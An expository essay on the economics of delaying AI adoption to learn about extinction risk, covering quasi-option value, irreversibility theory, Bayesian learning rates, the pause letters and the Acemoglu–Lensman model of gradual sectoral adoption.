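# The value of delaying AI adoption to learn about its risk of extinction

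## The decision to adopt now or wait

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may bring very large gains in medicine, science and economic growth. It may also carry some risk of ending humanity, and nobody knows how large that risk is. A society can adopt the technology now and get the gains immediately, without knowing the size of the risk. Or it can wait some years to try to learn more about the risk, while people go without the gains.

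Economists usually study such a choice by imagining a *planner* who decides for society as a whole. No real society has one, but the device separates what would be best from who would do it. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) asks how fast a planner should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain. Gans remarks that economists of innovation mostly worry about new technology spreading too slowly, whereas calls to slow AI down reflect the opposite worry. The harms Gans has in mind are mainly lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Extinction is a harder case, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the underlying reasoning in 1974 for decisions that destroy something permanently.

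### Hazard, belief and value

The *extinction hazard* is the chance per year that deployed AI ends humanity, given that it has not done so yet. The symbol λ stands for this hazard if the danger is real. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which a hazard of 0.01 a month lasts for a year. The monthly figures sum to 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is less than 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen in a given month only if it has not already happened. Gan (a different economist from Gans) is writing about a permanent loss of human control over AI, but the arithmetic is the same for extinction.

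*Belief*, written p, is the probability, given the evidence so far, that AI is dangerous. In the simplest models, AI is either safe, with no hazard, or dangerous, with hazard λ. Belief and hazard are easy to confuse, and confusing them leads to large errors. If p is 10 percent and λ is 0.12 a year, the chance of extinction in the first year of use is about 1.1 percent. If AI stays in use forever, the cumulative chance rises towards 10 percent but never exceeds it, because there is a 90 percent chance that AI is safe. A known hazard of 1.1 percent a year, however, would almost certainly cause extinction eventually.

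Evidence moves p by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. Suppose that p is 10 percent, that ten years of testing would have an even chance of exposing a dangerous AI, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If they expose the danger, p jumps to 100 percent. If they find nothing, the new belief is

(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 5.3 percent.

Gans uses the same rule and sums it up as "no news is good news". Evidence of this sort, which arrives without anyone deploying the technology, is called *learning while waiting*, and its rate is ℓ. An even chance in ten years corresponds to ℓ of about 0.07 a year. The alarm sounds in 5 cases out of 100 and stays silent in 95, so the average belief after the test is the same 10 percent the planner started with. Testing is useful only because the planner can act differently in the two cases.

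The planner compares actions by their *expected value*, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. He also supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would either kill everyone at once or cure ageing and raise that average to about 1,400 years. Launching it would then increase life expectancy if the chance of death is below roughly 97 percent. This first result depends on counting only the interests of existing people and on comparing an immediate launch with never launching, without considering a later launch. Bostrom compares the decision to that of a heart patient facing a risky operation. Such a patient may prefer surgery to no surgery but still want to wait for a better surgeon.

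*Discounting* gives a benefit less weight the later it comes. At a *discount rate* r of 3 percent a year, a benefit twenty years away counts for e^(−0.6), or about 55 percent, of the same benefit today. Two-period models instead use a *discount factor* β, the present value of one unit received in the next period. A high discount rate can favour either waiting or adopting early. If the gain from AI is mostly extra centuries of life, Bostrom finds that a high rate pushes the best launch date later, because it greatly reduces the weight of those centuries but barely reduces the weight of the danger of dying soon. A high rate can push the date earlier if AI would also make life much better from the first day.

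A choice is *irreversible* when society cannot undo it after bad news arrives. Irreversibility can be complete or hold only with some probability. Extinction is permanent, but AI adoption may be reversible. Society might be able to switch the technology off after a *warning*, a sign that reveals the danger and that humanity survives. Or it might not, because, as Gans suggests, going back to an older technology is difficult. News that arrives after adoption but before a disaster is useful only if society can still withdraw AI; otherwise, the news must arrive before adoption to help. Review after the fact cannot help with extinction, which is why the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues for assessing such risks in advance.

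### Three reasons for delay

People may want to delay AI to learn how large the hazard is, to reduce it, or simply to keep the world they have. These reasons often appear together in manifestos, but they call for different evidence. Invented numbers help to separate them. Suppose AI brings a gain of 100 units if it is safe and a loss of 500 if it is dangerous, and the probability p that it is dangerous is 10 percent. Adopting now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. Suppose also that a year's delay reduces all later gains and losses by 5 percent.

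Suppose first that a year of testing would settle whether the AI is safe. The planner waits, adopts only if it is, and has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 0.9 × 100 = 85.5. Waiting a year without the tests would yield only 0.95 × 40 = 38. The difference of 47.5 is the *quasi-option value*, which is the gain from keeping a choice open that comes from learning more before making it. The planner gains by avoiding adoption in the bad case, since testing does not make the AI any safer.

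However, waiting is worthwhile only if the information could change the decision. With these payoffs, the planner adopts whenever p is below one in six. If a study will move p either down to 5 percent or up to 15 percent, the planner will adopt either way, so waiting for even an excellent study loses 2 units and gains nothing. Bostrom also points out that safety tests are worth little in practice unless the people in charge are willing and able to base deployment decisions on the results.

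Now suppose that nobody learns more about how dangerous the AI is during the year, but researchers find a safeguard that halves the chance that a dangerous AI does its damage. The expected value of adopting rises to 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 500 = 70, or 66.5 after the delay. Waiting is again better than adopting now, this time because of *safety progress*, a fall in the hazard itself rather than better knowledge of its size. It involves no quasi-option value, because the planner would adopt with or without the safeguard.

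In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, objects to picturing AI as a throw of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because what developers and governments do changes the odds. This is a fair objection to any model in which people's actions can't change λ, but it doesn't show that waiting reliably makes AI safer. As Gan stresses, nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, so a planner who waits for safety progress is relying on an unknown amount.

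In practice the same laboratory often both learns about the risk and reduces it, because a test that exposes a flaw also shows engineers what to fix. Bostrom nonetheless models the two benefits separately. The best plan is then to launch if the tests come back clean enough and otherwise to keep working and testing, rather than to launch on a fixed date. Companies have made promises of roughly this form. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had pledged to pause development if a model reached the "critical" tier of its safety policy, until the company could build better controls. Under that pledge, information about the model triggers a pause meant for safety progress.

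The remaining reason to wait is that someone may like the present world, with its jobs and its pace of change, and want it to last. In the example, this person puts the value of safe AI well below 100. Bostrom observes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are comfortable and secure. The preference for the present world is legitimate, but evidence about extinction is not relevant to it.

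We can tell why someone wants to delay by asking whether they would still want to if they had a perfectly reliable answer about λ. Someone who wanted delay only in order to learn would have no further reason to wait. Someone who wanted time for safety progress would still want it if the answer were bad. Someone attached to the present world would want the delay whatever the answer was.

### From a six-month pause to pacing

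The public argument took shape with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023. A *pause* is a deliberate, temporary halt to developing or deploying AI. The signatories wanted every AI laboratory to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the halt, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the businessman Elon Musk, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who later built one of the formal models of waiting to learn about AI.

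The letter contains all three reasons for delay. It says developers should build powerful systems only once people are "confident" that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, which is a case for learning. It calls for laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit, which is a case for safety progress. It also asks whether to automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", which concerns what kind of world people want.

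Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) limited the pause to training larger models and left systems already on the market in use, a narrower demand than its reputation suggests. People would have kept learning from everyday use of GPT-4, but could have learned about its successors only through research. The organisers also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, which is probably right, but it is also very short for learning. At the rate in the earlier example, with ℓ at 0.07 a year, six months without an alarm would lower a 10 percent belief that AI is dangerous to about 9.7 percent. A six-month pause therefore makes sense as a way to learn about the danger only if research can teach us far faster than that. The organisers expected the governance work to take longer than six months, and hoped mainly that the companies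 would use the time to coordinate.

No pause followed. Six months later, Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". He said he had not expected the letter to stop them. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The ban had no end date and was to last at least until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it.

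In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help create the means to slow development, so that society would have "the option to buy time" (reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention could keep up. The employees' phrase sounds like quasi-option value, but they wanted the time mostly for security measures and stronger oversight. Most of the 2026 case for delay is a case for safety progress, so it needs evidence that safety work succeeds, not just that waiting is informative.

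### What decides the answer

A planner's decision to wait in order to learn depends on four quantities: how much society loses per year of delay, how bad and how permanent the harm would be, how fast society learns by waiting, and how fast it learns by deploying AI. Economists use theory to work out how each one affects the decision. They use simulations to calculate a length of delay from guesses at all four, which have to come from other sources.

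The loss per year of delay is the easiest quantity to observe. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. The loss is the share of those deaths that AI would have prevented, which has to be forecast, plus whatever else AI would have improved. The evidence for smaller gains is firmer. Gans cites several studies in which AI tools raised productivity, especially among less skilled or less experienced workers. Surveys and experiments can also measure how much people would give up for another year of caution.

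We can learn almost nothing about the size of the harm from observation, because no one has observed a species losing control of its own technology. Belief p and hazard λ have to come from argument and surveys of expert opinion. The size of the loss depends on ethics as much as on facts. It is the remaining years of people now alive if only they count, and vastly more if future generations count too. Bostrom notes that in the second case even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk. Whether society could withdraw AI after a warning is easier to study, because people have tried to halt or restrict other technologies before.

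The rate ℓ is how fast researchers learn about the risk during a delay. If ℓ is zero, delay has no quasi-option value, however terrible the danger. Gans calls this learning "lab learning" and treats it as an assumption that a modeller has to defend. The rate also depends partly on policy. Researchers learn very little during a pause if nobody pays for tests, so Gans wants any delay to come with measures that make the learning happen. The relevant evidence is what researchers have found by testing systems before release, and surveys of what they expect to find.

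*Learning from deployment* is evidence that arrives only because the technology is in use, at rate m. A high m can reverse the argument for waiting. If harms show up only in real use, a planner who waits learns nothing, and Gans finds that this generally favours faster adoption, more strongly when society can still back out. In that model, society survives the bad news and acts on it. With extinction, the first unmistakable evidence may be the event itself, so the value of learning from deployment depends heavily on whether a dangerous AI would give a warning first. People can count the small failures of deployed systems, but it is much harder to establish whether such failures would reliably come before a fatal one, since humanity has survived every system observed so far.

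## Theory: why waiting has value when a loss is permanent

Economists long judged a dam, a road or a logging permit by adding up its costs and benefits, using an average for every figure they did not know. They recommended going ahead if the benefits exceeded the costs. Two papers published in 1974 showed that this method leads economists to recommend too many projects when those projects would permanently destroy something and better information will be available later.

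Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, criticized studies of pollution damage for treating uncertain quantities as certain. Their example, which Sunstein (2008) retells in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, is a virgin redwood forest. The authorities can preserve it for wilderness recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, without yet knowing what either choice will be worth. They could still log the forest later if they preserved it now, but they could not undo the logging. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authorities should adjust the expected benefits of logging downward to account for "the loss of options it entails".

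The same year, Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered the case of planners deciding whether to destroy public forests to build a ring road around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible choices more often than they should. This is true even of a *risk-neutral* planner, who cares only about the average result. Henry called this the "irreversibility effect", and Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, later found it in the laboratory.

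In the models of Arrow, Fisher and Henry, a risk-neutral planner waits because waiting has the higher average payoff. The argument therefore doesn't depend on risk aversion, though people often hear it as a plea for caution, to be accepted or rejected according to temperament.

### The formula

Michael Hanemann restated both papers in a simpler model, which *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann 1989) sets out. A planner decides how much of a tract of wild land to develop in each of two periods. Developed land cannot become wilderness again. The planner knows what each use of the land is worth in the first period but not in the second. Benefits change in proportion to the area developed, so the best plan is always to develop all of the land or none.

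Write U₁ and U₂ for the benefits in the two periods, with 0 for wild land and 1 for developed land, and E for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. Suppose the planner leaves the land wild for now. If no news is coming, the planner can only compare two averages and pick the larger:

value of waiting without learning = U₁(0) + max{E[U₂(0)], E[U₂(1)]}.

If the truth will come out before the second period, the planner can pick the better use in each case, and the average runs over those best choices:

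value of waiting with learning = U₁(0) + E[max{U₂(0), U₂(1)}].

The quasi-option value is the difference:

QOV = E[max{U₂(0), U₂(1)}] − max{E[U₂(0)], E[U₂(1)]}.

The value of the news is never negative, because a planner who can choose separately for each possible piece of news could always make the same choice for all of them. This follows from Jensen's inequality. The value is zero if the planner would do the same thing whatever the news. The news makes no difference for land that the planner develops at once, because there is nothing left to choose. So the prospect of news can raise the value of waiting but not the value of developing now.

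In *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, Graham-Tomasi (1985) gives a more intuitive interpretation of quasi-option value when there are two possible states of the world. If development looks better on average, the quasi-option value is the expected regret, which is the chance that the planner will later want to undo the development multiplied by the loss in that case. It works like a tax on developing early, so the planner should go ahead now only if the extra first-period gain is bigger than the tax.

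Fisher and Hanemann applied the formula to a wild relative of corn found in Jalisco, Mexico. The plant is perennial and resists several viruses, so breeders might get a cheaper crop from it, provided nobody develops its habitat first. Fisher and Hanemann gave preservation a 25 percent chance of bringing any future benefit and development a 90 percent chance. The expected future benefits were $0.76 billion for preservation and $3.11 billion for development, yet the quasi-option value was still $0.33 billion. This meant that the immediate benefits of development had to exceed those of preservation by $0.33 billion, whereas on averages alone they would only have had to be larger. These figures are partly hypothetical, but they show that a chance to learn can have value even when the averages strongly favor development.

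### An illustration with AI

The same model applies to a planner deciding whether to adopt a powerful AI. The numbers below are only illustrative. Adoption brings a gain b of 1 in the first period, whether or not the AI is dangerous. In the second period, a safe AI brings a gain B of 20, while a dangerous one causes human extinction, a loss L of 200. The planner puts the probability p that the AI is dangerous at 2 percent. The planner does not discount the future and cannot reverse adoption. A planner who waits gets nothing in the first period but can still adopt in the second.

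| Plan | If AI is safe (98%) | If AI is dangerous (2%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 21 | −199 | 16.6 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then adopt | 20 | −200 | 15.6 |
| Wait, learn the truth, adopt only if safe | 20 | 0 | 19.6 |

A planner should wait if they will learn whether the AI is safe, but adopt now if they will learn nothing, because waiting would then only lose the first-period gain. The quasi-option value is 19.6 − 15.6 = 4. This equals p × L, the expected loss from adopting an AI that the planner would later want to undo. The gain B does not affect this value, because a planner who waits still gets all of B if the AI is safe.

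Full learning is a lot to ask of AI research. Suppose instead that waiting exposes a dangerous AI with probability q and never raises a false alarm. The quasi-option value is then q × p × L, or 4q, and the price of waiting is still b. Waiting wins when

q > b / (pL) = 1 / (0.02 × 200) = 25 percent.

So the planner should wait for any test that has more than a 25 percent chance of detecting a dangerous AI, even though the planner starts out 98 percent sure that AI is safe. At the earlier example's learning rate of ℓ = 0.07 a year, research would take about four years to reach 25 percent. Whether the planner should wait then depends on whether four years of AI are worth as little as a twentieth of everything that comes afterwards.

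A larger loss does not always make a weak test worth waiting for, because the 25 percent rule applies only to a planner who would adopt if no news came. If L is 2,000, perhaps because the planner also counts future generations, adopting now is worth 1 + 19.6 − 40 = −19.4, and a planner who will learn nothing should never adopt. Testing can help only if a clean result would justify adoption. With q at 40 percent it would not, since adopting after a clean result adds 19.6 − 0.6 × 40 = −4.4 to the plan's expected value. The planner would stay out whatever the test found, so the test has no quasi-option value. It has value only when q exceeds 51 percent. A planner who puts an enormous value on the future therefore has a case for waiting to learn only if good tests are available, and otherwise has a case for never adopting.

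### Two related quantities

The *value of information* is how much better off the planner is with the news than without it, making the best choice in each case. In the AI example, the best choice without news is to adopt now, for 16.6, and the best choice with full news is to wait, for 19.6. The value of information is therefore 3, while the quasi-option value is 4. Fisher and Hanemann explain that the two differ because quasi-option value is what the information is worth to someone who has already decided not to develop in the first period. It is never smaller than the ordinary value of information, and it can be positive even when waiting is a mistake. If b were 6, the planner should adopt now, for 21.6, but the quasi-option value would still be 4. Whether to delay therefore also depends on what the planner loses by waiting.

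Finance has a similar idea. A stock option gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price. In a 1994 book, the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treated investment projects the same way. Their option value is the most a firm can get if it may invest now or later, minus the most it can get if it must invest now or never. For the AI planner this is 19.6 − 16.6 = 3. The economists Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that this option value differs from quasi-option value. Fisher had argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that the two were the same, but later conceded the point.

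The two measures differ in Dixit and Pindyck's example of a widget factory, for which *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) calculates both. The factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 today and, from next year on, for either 100 or 300 with equal odds. At 10 percent interest, building now is worth 600, waiting a year and building regardless of the price is worth 545.5, and waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 772.7. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the gain from this last option over building now, about 173. The quasi-option value is its gain over waiting and building regardless, about 227.

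Under the rules in Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), both measures lead to the same decision. The planner should wait if the Dixit–Pindyck value is positive. With quasi-option value, the planner must first add the value of being able to go ahead later without any news, then compare the sum with the value of going ahead now. In the AI example that is 4 + 15.6 against 16.6, so waiting is better by 3. Traeger also shows that impatience can make going ahead now the better choice. A project that costs 1 and pays back either 4 or nothing, with equal odds, is worth 1 today. Waiting to learn the payoff is worth 1.5β, where β is the discount factor, so waiting is better only if β is above two-thirds.

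The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, adds to the confusion over terms by measuring waiting against the better of the two immediate choices, which would make the quasi-option value 3 in the AI example. The chapter is more useful on how much quasi-option value matters in practice, though few estimates exist. One study of tropical forest in Costa Rica found that it justified more conservation but mattered much less than estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly. The same may well be true of AI, where an error in b or L could easily matter more than the refinement that Arrow, Fisher and Henry introduced.

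### Where the effect can fail

Fisher and Hanemann assume that what the planner learns does not depend on how much land the planner has developed, and they call this assumption "very important." It is reasonable for wild corn, since researchers find out what a plant is good for by studying it, not by developing its habitat. It is a much bolder assumption for AI, where it means that all evidence comes from learning while waiting and none from deployment.

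Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result only for all-or-nothing choices or for benefits that rise linearly, but many real decisions are about how much to do. In 1980 Larry Epstein found one condition under which expecting better information lowers the best first-period choice, and another under which it raises it. Both depend on how the payoff from an extra unit today varies with what the planner will later believe. Epstein also gave examples that seemed to contradict the irreversibility effect.

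One of these concerns a firm that buys machines now and hires workers later, once it knows the price of its product. The prospect of learning the price leads the firm to buy fewer machines if workers can easily replace them, but can lead it to buy more if workers cannot. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the firm is seeking flexibility in both cases. It wants to keep open the range of output it can produce later, and when workers are poor substitutes for machines, a large stock of machines gives it a wider range.

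Narain and colleagues found that the irreversibility effect can fail in another of Epstein's examples, in which a saver will soon learn what return savings will earn. Saving more now keeps more choices open, so the effect predicts higher savings. But a saver who strongly dislikes uneven spending over time may save less, because better information will let them divide their money more wisely in later years, and they balance that gain by spending more today. In their simulations, which separated the dislike of uneven spending from the dislike of risk, only the dislike of uneven spending caused the failure. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports the same exception and adds that the effect holds whenever information is worth more to a planner who has kept more flexibility.

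Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) reached a stricter conclusion about a problem closer to AI, a useful product that may later turn out to do damage. They found that expected scientific progress justifies using less of the product today only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence here means how strongly an uncertain future makes someone hold resources back. Such a condition is sensible because a society that will know more later will also cope better later, which is a reason to worry less now. Narain and colleagues answer that the condition guarantees the effect, but that the effect can also occur without it.

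This reasoning applies to gradual adoption, but not to the all-or-nothing decision whether to launch a single system that might be fatal. A planner who cares a great deal about fairness between generations and expects people in thirty years to be richer and better informed might respond to the prospect of better knowledge by using somewhat more AI now.

### When waiting is hard to undo

Keeping the redwoods for another year closes off no options, but climate policy involves permanent losses on both sides. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early, but a power company can't recover the money it spends on cutting them, which is a reason to wait until the science is clearer. Charles Kolstad in 1996 and Alistair and David Ulph in 1997 asked whether the prospect of learning about climate damage justifies stricter policy today, and neither analysis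 found that it always does. Sunstein quotes Fisher conceding that, in the abstract, the theory doesn't determine which choice to favor. In Sunstein's view, the choice depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side. For the climate, he thinks the permanent damage from warming justifies the permanent cost of controlling it.

Delaying AI also causes permanent losses. If AI would have cured diseases, some of the 62 million people who die each year would have lived without the delay. In his essay, Sunstein separates two meanings of "irreversible". A loss can be serious because it is permanent, or an action can be harmful because it removes a choice that someone will want later. Deaths during a delay are irreversible in the first sense. They count fully in b, and if they raise b above 4 in the AI example, the planner should adopt AI even though a perfect test is on the way. They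 do not create a separate option value, because a planner who waits can still adopt AI later.

Waiting is worth less if the delay might become permanent, either because the public turns against AI for good or because the institutions that imposed the halt never lift it. The value of waiting for a perfect test is then 19.6 multiplied by the probability that adoption remains possible. If the risk of permanent delay exceeds about 15 percent, adopting now is better. With a test that catches only half of dangerous systems, that threshold falls to about 6 percent.

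Adoption may be less final than the example assumes. In *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, Mäler and Fisher allow irreversibility to have a price and a probability. If society can withdraw a dangerous AI with probability a, adopting now is worth 16.6 + 4a, which is more than waiting is worth when a is above 75 percent. This assumes that researchers will learn by the second period whether AI is dangerous, even if no one has adopted it, and that no disaster strikes before then. A planner who could almost certainly switch the technology off in time has little reason to give up the first-period gain.

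### Should governments wait before regulating?

Opponents of early AI laws use the same reasoning to argue for delaying regulation. In *The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators also hold a real option, because they can act now or wait until they know more. A new rule gives up some of that flexibility, so its benefits have to cover the value of the lost option as well as the direct costs. Rinehart accepts that technology moves faster than law but thinks that legislating faster, the usual response, risks locking in the wrong rules before anyone knows where the problems are. He adds that delaying new statutes would not leave AI ungoverned, because federal agencies already have consumer protection powers, product recalls and more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other documents.

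The argument for waiting to regulate is the Arrow–Fisher argument applied to a law instead of a logging permit. It holds if passing the law is harder to undo than waiting. This is sometimes true, because companies can't recover what they spend on compliance and laws often outlast the reasons for them. Waiting to see where problems arise is reasonable for harms such as biased hiring software, because society can observe the damage, compensate the victims and write a better rule afterwards.

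The comparison reverses when the risk is extinction, because a legislature can repeal a mistaken law but can't undo an extinction. The language of options also tends to hide a difference between postponing adoption and postponing regulation. When a planner postpones adoption, the dangerous activity stops while the evidence comes in, but when a government postpones regulation, companies keep deploying AI. If adoption is hard to reverse, a government that keeps its own option open by waiting to regulate is letting society lose the option to wait.

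Rinehart argues that detection matters more than prevention for existential risk. In the AI example, however, detection has value only because the planner can still refuse to adopt. Recall powers would help only if the danger could be seen before it did its damage and the authorities could act within that time. Passing a statute can take years, so the option to legislate later is worth less the faster AI develops. Detection may also require legislation. A duty to let outsiders test a system before release would raise q, so a government that delays imposing one also delays the information it says it is waiting for.

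The argument for regulatory patience is a good one against restrictions that would be hard to lift, as the 15 percent and 6 percent limits above suggest. In the example, a temporary halt loses the planner 1, but a permanent one loses the whole 16.6 that adopting now would have brought. That is a reason to give any restriction an expiry date and to fund the tests legislators would need to decide whether to renew it.

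## Theory: a danger that time reveals

The wild-land model has two periods, and new information arrives only once. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extend the same reasoning to a technology that could spread through a whole economy over decades while evidence about its dangers builds up. With generative AI in mind, they asked how fast a planner should let it spread. In their numerical example, full adoption takes between 40 and 60 years.

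The model's answer depends on the assumption that society learns about the danger simply as time passes, at the same speed whether it uses AI everywhere or nowhere.

### The model

The economy has many sectors, such as schools, banks and hospitals. Each starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one. The old technology has quality Q_O, which grows at 2 percent a year in the example. The new technology's quality, Q_N, starts at the same level but grows faster, at either 2.6 or 3.8 percent. A sector produces Q_O with the old technology and αQ_N with the new, where α measures how well the new technology suits the sector. In the example, α is 1 in every sector.

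The planner's belief p that the new technology will bring a disaster starts at 20 percent. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate of 0.05 a year, for an average wait of 20 years. Acemoglu and Lensman call this rate λ. Here it is ℓ, the rate of learning while waiting, because the disaster arrives at the same rate even if nobody has adopted the technology.

Once the disaster arrives, every sector using the new technology suffers damage of δQ_N a year, while sectors that never switched suffer none. The damage rate δ varies evenly across sectors, from one to five times output. Because damage is proportional to Q_N, a more capable technology does more harm, just as an AI that writes better can produce more persuasive disinformation. The planner would then like to return to the old technology, but each sector that has switched is locked in with probability η, which is one half in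 the example. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning.

While no disaster arrives, belief falls according to Bayes' rule:

dp/dt = −ℓ p (1 − p).

The rule is simpler in terms of odds. Over t quiet years, the odds that a disaster is coming, p/(1 − p), shrink to e^(−ℓt) times their starting value. They start at 1 to 4, and after 20 quiet years they are about 1 to 11, a belief of 8.4 percent.

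### When a sector should switch

The planner compares what a sector gains from the new technology this year with the expected loss from being locked in. With r as the discount rate and g_O and g_N as the two growth rates, the sector should switch if

αQ_N − Q_O > pℓη × [ Q_O/(r − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(r − g_N) ].

The term pℓη is the chance per year that the disaster arrives and traps the sector. The bracket is the loss from being trapped, which is the output the old technology would have produced from then on plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. Dividing by the discount rate minus the growth rate gives the present value of a stream that grows forever.

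In year 30 of the example, with slower growth and a discount rate of 4 percent, the new technology is about 20 percent better than the old one, and belief in the danger has fallen to 5.3 percent. In units of the old technology's yearly output, switching gains 0.20 a year, while the expected loss is 0.18 in a sector where damage would be twice output and 0.29 where it would be three times output. The planner should therefore switch the safer sector and keep the old technology in the other.

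Rearranging the condition gives a damage threshold L. With R for the ratio Q_O/Q_N,

L = α + (r − g_N) × [ (α − R)/(pℓη) − R/(r − g_O) ],

and a sector should switch when its δ is below L. The threshold rises as belief falls and as the new technology pulls ahead, so the planner starts with the safest sectors and works upwards. Each sector has its own switching date, and before a disaster none ever switches back.

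Adoption is gradual because the sectors differ. If they were all alike, the planner would still wait, but would then adopt AI in every sector at once. With damages of three times output in every sector, this would happen after about 35 years at the slower growth rate and 48 years at the faster one.

Adoption is also usually *convex*: it starts slowly and speeds up. When p is small, the damage the planner can accept is roughly proportional to 1/p, so halving p nearly doubles it. This shape depends more on the model's assumptions than the delay does. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman let sectors differ in how well the technology suits them, rather than in how much damage it could do. Learning then pushes adoption to start fast and slow down.

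### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

In this model, faster improvement in the technology leads the planner to adopt more of it until some date, and less after that. Faster improvement widens the quality gap, which raises the threshold, but it also makes the damage in locked-in sectors grow faster. The second effect eventually becomes larger than the first.

A sector with damages of three times output illustrates the size of the second effect. If the sector is locked in, damages exceed output by twice its output every year. The present value of that excess is 143 times the sector's current yearly output at 2.6 percent growth, and 1,000 times at 3.8 percent. Delaying adoption by a year costs only one year's gain.

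As g_N approaches r, (r − g_N) shrinks to zero while the bracket in the threshold formula stays finite, so L falls to α. Every sector has damages of at least α, so none adopts. Acemoglu and Lensman explain that the technology's discounted benefits then become almost infinite. A short delay barely reduces these benefits, but a lock-in turns them into an almost infinite loss.

The result holds only if damages are both large and proportional to capability. The abstract of the earlier version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), included only proportionality; the published abstract adds that damages must be large. If δ is below α, the new technology is still worth something after a disaster, and the planner goes back to the old one only until the new one has improved enough. If damage takes half of a sector's output, the new technology beats the old one, even after a disaster, once it is twice as good.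 That takes 116 years from the start at the slower growth rate but only 39 at the faster one. Faster growth shortens the period in which lock-in is harmful, so it speeds up adoption, and adoption no longer falls to zero as g_N approaches r.

Acemoglu and Lensman also modeled damages that stay fixed as the technology improves. In that case, faster growth again leads to faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. They consider proportional damages more realistic for AI, which is reasonable for misuse, since a more capable technology can usually do more harm as a weapon. They add that if the planner doesn't know how large the damages would be, any chance of large ones lengthens the best delay, even when the expected damages are small.

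### Forty to sixty years

The threshold formula gives the whole path of adoption in the example, provided no disaster arrives.

| Year | Belief that a disaster is coming | Sectors adopted, 2.6% growth | Sectors adopted, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Adoption begins around year 9 if the technology grows at 3.8 percent a year and around year 18 if it grows at 2.6 percent, because a better technology is worth some risk sooner. Adoption of the slower-growing technology overtakes that of the faster-growing one around year 22. The slower-growing technology reaches every sector in about 43 years, compared with about 59 years for the faster-growing one.

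Much of the early delay arises because the two technologies start out equally good, so adopting the new one at first would bring risk and no gain. This part of the delay has little to do with learning. If the new technology started 50 percent better and grew at 2.6 percent, the planner should adopt it in about 12 percent of sectors immediately and in all of them within about 29 years. The delay for an AI that is already very useful should therefore be shorter than the headline figures.

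The starting belief also matters a lot. Acemoglu and Lensman started from a survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10 percent, and doubled that figure to allow for lesser disasters. A later survey of 2,778 researchers led to headlines about a 5 percent chance of extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. With a starting belief of 5 percent, full adoption would take about 24 years at the slower growth rate and 35 at the faster one.

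Other definitions of disaster would raise the number. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 percent. The model's inputs imply only about 14 percent over the same span, but for a far worse disaster, a permanent loss of one to five times output wherever the technology is in use. Someone has to decide which event the planner is trying to avoid before using surveys to set the starting belief.

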